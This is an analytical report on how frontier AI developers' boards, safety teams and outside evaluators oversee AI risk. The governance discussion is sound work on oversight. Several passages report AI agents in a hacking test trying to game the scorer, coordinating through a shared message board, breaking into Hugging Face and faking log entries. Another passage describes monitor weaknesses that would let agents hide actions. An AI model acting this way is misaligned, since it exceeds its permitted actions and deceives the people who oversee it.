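In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain why a chief executive might withhold information from directors even when he has no scandal to hide. Directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. The more he tells them, the better their advice will be, but the more easily they can interfere with his plans. An independent board monitors more strictly, so he risks more by being frank with it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

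A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could affect safety. Suppose a chief executive knows that a model is dangerous but wants to release it anyway. The directors' advice is worth *a* to him, and a blocked release would cost him *c*. If the directors learn of the danger, they block the release with probability *s*, which measures how strict they are. If he says nothing, they still have a chance *d* of finding out from someone else. He tells them if

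*a* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *s* × *c*

Let *a* be 3 and *c* be 10. The table shows what share of dangerous releases the board would block if it discovered 10% or 70% of hidden dangers without his help.

| Chance that an informed board blocks the release | Releases blocked when directors find 1 hidden danger in 10 | Releases blocked when directors find 7 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
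| 60% | 6% | 60% |
| 90% | 9% | 90% |

When a board has few sources of its own, the chief executive stops talking to it if it would block 90% of the dangers it knew about. It then blocks fewer releases than a board that would block 30%. If the directors can find out most things for themselves, the chief executive gains so little by hiding a danger that he would rather tell them and get their advice. A head of safety who reports directly to the board therefore gives it her own information and also makes the chief executive more candid.

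The theory fits safety decisions imperfectly. A chief executive may not value the directors' advice on technical questions, especially if his own researchers know more. In that case *a* is close to zero, and he will tell even a friendly board only what the rules require. But lying to directors can end his career, and the simple version of the theory leaves out this reason for candour.

California's terms give OpenAI's committee better access to information. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever its directors receive about AI safety. But he won't learn of a problem this way if the executives tell neither board about it.

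Adams and Ferreira also consider countries where companies have two boards, one to supervise management and another to take part in running the company. This separation can let a chief executive seek advice from one board without giving the other information it could use against him. OpenAI also has two boards, but most of its directors sit on both, so the chief executive can hardly tell one board something without the other learning it.

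### Who chooses the directors

A director who sides with the safety team could be voted out at the next election. Anthropic tries to protect some of its directors through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The Trust holds a special class of shares whose only important power is to elect directors, and the number it elects was to grow in stages to three out of five. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five, including Christiano, and trustees choose their successors. By 2025 they had appointed at least two directors, the software executive Jay Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

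A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which weakens it. Anthropic did not say how large that majority must be when it announced the arrangement. The trustees also rely on the company for most of what they know, and they are not known to have publicly opposed management. Both of those appointees came from business rather than safety research. The Trust might make a difference only in a serious conflict, and outsiders have not yet seen one.

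At Meta, Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, which give him about three-fifths of all the votes, enough to elect every director himself. A Meta safety committee could still advise him, warn him about legal risks and resign in public, and its members would owe a legal duty to the other shareholders too. But if they blocked a release he wanted, he could replace them at the next annual meeting.

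xAI became part of SpaceX, as Khaleej Times mentions, and Musk is SpaceX's chief executive. Filings with the US communications regulator some years before the merger gave him nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes. It is not confirmed how the merger affected his share.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Could the chief executive remove a director who sided with the safety team? |
|---|---|---|
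| Anthropic | The trustees choose up to a majority, and other shareholders choose the rest | Not alone |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors and the company's directors | Not alone, but he sits on both boards |
| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, whose two founders together hold just over half the votes | No, but the founders could |
| Meta | Shareholders, with the chief executive holding most of the votes | Yes |
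| xAI | Shareholders of SpaceX | Yes, if Musk still holds most of the votes |

OpenAI's directors have more formal protection from their chief executive than Meta's do. But while Zuckerberg's power does not depend on his employees' loyalty, that loyalty helped Altman prevail over OpenAI's board in 2023 without a controlling shareholding. Outsiders should therefore also ask how easily a company could replace its chief executive. A board is likely to be bolder if it has agreed on a successor and investors would not follow the old chief executive elsewhere.

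### Internal audit as a source for the board

Above all, the directors need a source of information that the chief executive does not control. Jonas Schuett proposes an internal audit function to give them one. He distinguishes this function, the third line of the three lines model, from "internal audit" in the looser sense, which might mean any test that a company runs on its own model. The third line checks the company's risk management and reports to the board.

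An internal auditor would check whether the company's tests could detect that a model can help build a weapon, rather than test the model herself. She might choose five past releases, compare the raw test results with the summaries given to executives, and check whether anyone had lowered a passing score. She could then check whether the directors had seen the same warnings as the executives.

The Hugging Face incident shows what such an auditor might have found. OpenAI used software to monitor its models' written reasoning, but Not For Private Gain quotes the company's later acknowledgment that this software "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An auditor with a list of every place where the company ran its models could have found the gap by asking which of them it monitored. This would have required patience and access more than hacking skill. The directors could then have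 demanded a date for fixing it.

Schuett expects three main benefits: finding practices that don't work, giving the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and offering whistleblowers someone to talk to. An auditor could have helped the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in. If the executives dismissed a warning, the auditor could take it to the board without revealing who had made it.

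Research on ordinary companies gives the proposal some support, but none of this evidence comes from AI developers. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. The association may exist because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors. One of the studies also measures a fall in perceived risk, which could happen without any fall in actual risk.

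He also concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its benefits depend on the auditors' ability. The friction matters because auditors would take up the time of testers already rushing to finish before a launch. Senior managers could capture the auditors in the same ways they could capture a safety team.

Finding people with the technical ability may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Many internal auditors trained in accounting, and few could tell whether a test for deception in a model was any good. Those who could would probably earn more by building models. A mixed team of career auditors and a few researchers seems best. The auditors would insist on records and access, and the researchers would never have to return to model development, so they would not need to please future managers there.

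Another limit is that auditors mostly compare what a company does with what it is supposed to do. If its safety framework sets the danger threshold too high, the staff could follow it perfectly and pass the audit. The people who wrote the framework would also have to be open to the auditor's criticism. Audits are slow, too. An auditor who visits a department once a year might find a weakness in time to prevent a break-in, but she won't interrupt one that takes three days.

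No frontier developer is confirmed to have adopted Schuett's proposal in full. Meta and Alphabet, as listed companies, have internal auditors who report to a committee of directors. These auditors usually review areas such as financial controls and legal compliance, and there is no confirmation that they examine tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for legal and compliance reviews, but it is unclear whether the reviewers report to the board. California's terms also require the company to have an Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors, but *Not For Private Gain* found no public confirmation that the committee existed. If OpenAI listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange, the exchange's rules would require an internal audit function but would not specify how much of its work should concern AI.

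### When the board appoints the head of safety

A company could also leave its safety team where it is and change who controls its head's job. Suppose Saachi Jain's team at OpenAI stayed under Mia Glaese's daily management, but the Safety and Security Committee appointed the team's head, set her pay and had sole power to remove her. She would still report administratively to Glaese, but functionally to the committee.

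| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes | The committee chooses the head and can keep her in post against the executives' wishes | Managers can still reorganise her staff |
| Who sets pay and budget | The committee sets the head's pay | Executives set her staff's pay and the team's computing budget |
| What the team can see | Nothing directly | The team depends on model developers for early access |
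| What it can stop | Nothing directly | The team can advise, and the executives or the committee decide |
| Whom it can tell | The head can speak to the committee without permission | Her staff and the public gain no new rights |

This would remove the most obvious reason for the head of safety to soften a verdict, because Glaese could no longer offer her a promotion or threaten her job. In Tirole's terms, the favours executives could offer for her silence would be worth less to her, so a smaller reward would be enough to make her report. Her staff would still depend on the executives for their pay, so a tester who wanted a rise might soften a result before the head saw it.

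The directors would probably hear more. If Glaese, Chen and Altman each passed on 80% of the serious objections that reached them, the committee would hear about 51% of the head's objections. If she also took 70% of them straight to the committee, and the two routes worked independently, it would hear about 85%. That figure is the best case, since the objections she hesitates to raise with directors may be the same ones that managers hold back. In the experiment, internal auditors gave directors lower risk assessments than they gave managers, which is a reason to expect some hesitation.

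The main danger of the change is that Adams and Ferreira's argument applies to colleagues as well as chief executives. A research manager who knows that the head of safety works for the board may stop inviting her to early meetings. Her job would then be secure, but she would learn about each model only when it was nearly finished. The committee could prevent much of this by giving her team direct access to training records and test logs. It could also approve the team's computing budget and meet her regularly without executives present.

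None of this requires giving the head of safety a veto. Under California's terms, the committee can already halt a release, and she can ask it to do so if she can reach it quickly. In an emergency, she would also need a way to pause work until the directors could meet.

The same reform would achieve much less at Meta, where the chief executive could replace the directors who appointed the head of safety. At Anthropic, its effect would depend on how many directors the trustees had chosen and whether those directors wanted the responsibility. A board keen on growth might also appoint a head of safety who shares its view and so has little need of its protection.

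Outsiders would benefit only if they could see the result. After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, three researchers published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to the committee. Kolter disclosed the two formal delays only because he was called to testify in a lawsuit. The committee could instead publish a short statement with each major release, giving the head of safety's recommendation, its own decision and any conditions it had set. The public would then know the same day if the committee had approved a release against her advice. The statement could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

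## Can outside auditors supply what an internal team cannot?

An AI company's executives cannot fire an outside assessor's staff or promote them for a favourable verdict, but they can decide whether to let the assessor in, how long it may stay and what data it receives. OpenAI tried such an arrangement in summer 2026, when it invited three researchers to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

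### The Hugging Face investigation

In July OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an AI agent must break into a target program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw, which means many of the agents had an impossible task.

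While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the store from which they downloaded software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted clues about how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to check their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

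OpenAI had already described the message boards in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, earlier in August. The outside investigators added their own count of the agents and an explanation of the agents' motive. They also found that about 7% of the records they examined contained faked entries, because some agents had learned to appear to run one command while running another. Such fakes make it harder to supervise AI agents by reading their logs. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

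Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. At first they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 records from a broader search.

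The additional time and data let them correct a mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that recurred on the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to one agent, which had handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they might well have published the mistake.

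METR took no fee for the investigation, as is its usual policy, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. This is unlikely to have made METR's verdict more favorable, since it was less than 1% of the funding commitments of around $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August 2026. METR depends on OpenAI much more for access, which no donor can provide.

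Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Their admission makes them more believable, but it also shows that evaluators can feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay them.

### What the investigators could not check

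OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. One, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The answer, that the impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, was useful, but it was also convenient for OpenAI because it shifts some of the blame from the models to the test.

The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had gone and whether the planned repairs would prevent another. It also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may dispute that count, but nobody could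 have used the August investigation to check it.

The investigators also could not experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems, and they relied on OpenAI's word that the records were unredacted. To test how complete the records were, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the records for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. An auditor can use the same method to catch a careless or dishonest selection of evidence if there is a second source to compare it with.

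Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had other AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, and the investigators could not rule out that these readers had lied. OpenAI's own safety staff would face the same problem, although they would have more than six days to check the results.

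OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. But METR's investigators could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's description of the redactions instead of OpenAI's judgment about what to remove.

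METR had weaker rights in two other projects at OpenAI around the same time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot* reported that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified the company's statement that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

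Within about three months, METR published work on one company under three different sets of terms. An outsider who reads that "METR evaluated the model" needs to know which terms applied to judge how much the evaluation is worth.

### From the September pledges to the contracts

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of the access employees have. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

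In negotiations with outside evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

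Both companies worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. This fear is reasonable because the same few organisations examine most of the leading developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. Also in August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its external partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the limits of the partners' own cybersecurity tests.

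One proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but an evaluator who knows only one company may not notice that its practices are unusually poor. Another proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. That would make it harder to steal information, but also harder for anyone to tell an evaluator something in confidence.

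More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against company retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, adds that the company encourages this sharing.

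METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI in August, mainly because the categories are fixed beforehand and the evaluators can talk to anyone.

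The exception for model architecture could matter a lot, because some new designs make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had warned about this. An evaluator who cannot see the design would have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it had this problem.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | What the evaluator receives | Publication |
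|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | Not confirmed | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | METR | Access similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable review from SecureBio, so a favourable one should persuade an outsider less than a favourable review from METR, even if SecureBio's scientists are just as good. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, but had not settled the details of Faculty's access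 and reporting when it announced the partnership in September.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's policy of refusing payment fits that standard. What Anthropic pays Faculty or SecureBio, if anything, is unconfirmed.

METR's earlier work gives some reason to believe it will speak up. In May METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI's ability to speed up AI research. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and that the staff survey it relied on was little evidence of the overall level of risk. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, later summed up METR's position on a risk report as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk was low. Five months after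 METR's public criticism, Anthropic kept it as a reviewer and gave it more access than before. Anthropic may have valued the criticism, or it may have thought that dropping its best-known reviewer would look worse than keeping it.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that this comparison works against Anthropic, since big banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people needed AI agents to get through the records of a single incident, which supports his point as far as the volume of reading is concerned. Anthropic also chose METR and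 could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme, with four assessors, on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access to staff | Payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | People OpenAI has approved; others only after Apollo has involved OpenAI | Not confirmed | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
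| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Not confirmed | Not confirmed; METR's policy is to accept free use of models but no fee | Findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information; details not confirmed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not confirmed | Findings after redaction, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
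| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Some findings as the work goes on; details not confirmed |

According to the website Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier policy, from 2025, was to pay assessors in money or subsidised computing power and never to tie payment to the result. It is unclear whether that policy covers these agreements. A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to give a favourable assessment, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to please the company.

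Goodfire's position is the oddest of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire is not simply after OpenAI's money, but its work is closer to helping build the product than to auditing it.

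Several researchers objected that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Her comments appeared in an NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

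Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. His former colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

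OpenAI replied that there are no established standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is a fair defence of the work as a first step, since Apollo and Transluce can do useful research on these terms. But it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September if the company did not yet know how to provide it.

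The approved list does little harm when an assessor wants to know how a particular test works, because a few specialists can explain it. It makes finding a problem that nobody has mentioned much harder. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee not on the list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, and after the October dismissals few would want to raise one openly.

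Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This disclosure is useful because readers can draw their own inference from the refusal, though they would still not learn what the employee had said.

Access to Slack would help because staff wrote the messages without preparing them for an auditor. It would also let auditors choose what to read. Suppose that one in 100 discussions among model developers mentions a serious fault that the company hasn't reported. The chance that an auditor who reads *n* discussions at random will see at least one is

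1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 discussions, that is about 95%. If the company picks the 300 discussions, the formula no longer applies, and the auditor sees the fault only if the company chooses to show it or fails to notice it. OpenAI could keep most of its messages private by letting an assessor draw a random sample, read it on the premises and publish only what is relevant to the agreed questions.

The programme's biggest gap is that none of its four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, an omission thezvi points out. Transluce comes closest, but only in its second assessment, planned for early 2027, when it expects to receive information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

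### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

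They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in their experiment to the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system's reports were almost worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Out of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean report, and even if every unfavourable report was correct, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A clean report should therefore have lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

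Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining. More honest auditing also led the plants to reduce their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

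The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Most of the effect may have come from random assignment, or from the auditors' fear of being caught by the engineers who repeated their measurements.

The main weakness of AI audits is that developers choose their own auditors. METR has dealt with the problem of fees by refusing them, but OpenAI and Anthropic can still give the next project to someone else if an evaluator becomes troublesome, without explaining why. AI audits also lack routine repeat measurements. Nobody repeats part of METR's work to check it, and few organisations would have both the skill and the access to do so.

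Copying the Gujarat system would be hard because very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. A pool of four evaluators is small for random assignment, and some of them specialise in different problems. Developers could still pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the evaluators and rotate them every year or two. A second evaluator could repeat a tenth of the first one's tests. Evaluators would have no equivalent of a legal limit on particle emissions, so two honest ones might disagree about whether a model was safe, but they should at least agree on what it did in a given test.

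Gujarat's regulator also required the audits, so a plant could not avoid an honest auditor by having none.

### How sure can an audit make anyone?

An AI audit can be anything from a short test of one product to a long inspection of a whole company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 with a proposal to rate audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness at OpenAI until 2024, heads the institute. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with dozens of co-authors, sets out the levels.

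At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can assess mainly one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company. AAL-1 matches the best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and his co-authors recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more confidential information and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way. Brundage and his co-authors consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

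These levels are useful because an honest audit at AAL-1 can still miss deliberate deception. OpenAI's November assessments look closer to AAL-1, since each is limited to a narrow question and agreed evidence. METR's work at Anthropic may be approaching AAL-2, although six people can hardly cover the whole company. No independent body is known to have rated either arrangement.

Brundage and his co-authors also propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Developers constantly change their models, safeguards and software, which can make a finding wrong within a month. The co-authors recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor.

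To enforce all this, the AVERI proposal suggests a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Without such a body, the evaluators may largely set the standards for their own work. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, though it does not commit their employers.

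The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI seems from its name to be a body of this kind. It is not confirmed who would run it, whether it could discipline auditors, or whether it has started work.

### Which jobs can outsiders take over?

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the easiest work for outsiders to take over, since they need only the model, computing power and enough time. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model and a version without the usual restrictions, and could read the model's reasoning. But a company can change a model or its safeguards after outsiders finish testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a problem with the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then could not verify the final version. OpenAI said that its own outside testers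 had confirmed the repair, but the public had no independent way to check this.

Outsiders can also attack safeguards, and may do it better than the people who built them. The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring found weaknesses that the company's staff had missed. The researchers could not repair the system or keep watching it after they left, so the internal team still had to do both.

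Alignment research gains less from independence than auditing does. Who pays a researcher doesn't affect whether their method for training more honest models works. Outside specialists such as Goodfire can contribute, but the developer has to apply their methods.

Independence matters most for checking whether a company follows its own rules, and outsiders have so far done little of this. METR's right to publish on Anthropic's practices is their best chance yet to do more. METR used to be modest about its role, stating in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

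No outside assessor at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have the authority to halt work, and most arrive too late to use it even if they had it. METR and Redwood published their account of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. In June and early July, when somebody could still have halted the tests, only OpenAI's employees knew about the warning signs.

Those employees are also the outsiders' best source. METR said its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025 drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. At OpenAI, the investigators needed staff to tell them how the company had assembled their data, and a researcher there helped them check millions of further entries in the software store. An auditor can ask for a document only if she knows or suspects it exists. The two employees who had reportedly warned of poor monitoring could have quickly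 told an auditor where to look.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. It also said that a full investigation of a serious incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Private interviews would probably improve an evaluator's work the most for the least money, and would also let the internal safety team raise concerns without going through the chief executive.

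In the earlier invented example, a chief executive withheld three in four of an independent team's objections, so an outsider who heard no objection should have been only 91.7% confident that a model was safe. Suppose that an embedded evaluator learns of half the withheld objections and publishes them. An outsider who still hears no objection should then be 94.6% confident. If the evaluator learns of only one withheld objection in ten because staff fear dismissal, that figure should be only 92.3%.

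## Do any rules require the team to be independent?

No known American law specifies whom an AI company's safety team must answer to. State laws mostly require developers to publish their procedures or hire outside auditors. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, because it calls for developers to keep the executive who monitors risk separate from the executives who run research and products. Signing the Code is voluntary, as was signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to "empower" an internal team.

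### The White House Accord, layer by layer

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times).

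The Accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

The first is a set of "robust internal controls" that monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions during training and deployment. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. In the three lines model, this work belongs to the first line.

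The Accord also requires each company to "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work as intended and that any issues are fixed. Taken literally, this means the team needs some power over the people who have to fix the issues, because it can't otherwise ensure that they do. But the Accord doesn't define "empower", so a company could give the team a list of issues to follow up and call that empowerment.

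The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work. The Accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own.

Finally, the Accord requires an independent committee of the board to oversee the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors, and to receive reports from all of them. This is the only part of the Accord that affects the internal team's reporting line. It lets the team report its findings to the directors, but does not specify whether the chief executive may edit them first.

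The Accord calls the outside auditor and the board committee "independent", but not the internal team. None of the four layers mentions who appoints, pays or can remove the team. A company could therefore put the same research executive in charge of both the controls and the team that checks them, and still claim to have kept its commitments.

### Can anyone enforce it?

Trump called the document "morally binding", but it "carries no legal weight", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). The White House announced no way of enforcing it.

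Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might still punish a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC would have to show that the promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them. A first case of this kind usually ends in an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

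This route works best for precise promises. If a company said that only its board committee could dismiss the head of safety, and the chief executive then dismissed her, the promise would plainly be false. The commission would find it much harder to prove that a company had failed to "empower" a team. The Cato Institute asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust".

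### The case for the Accord, and the case against

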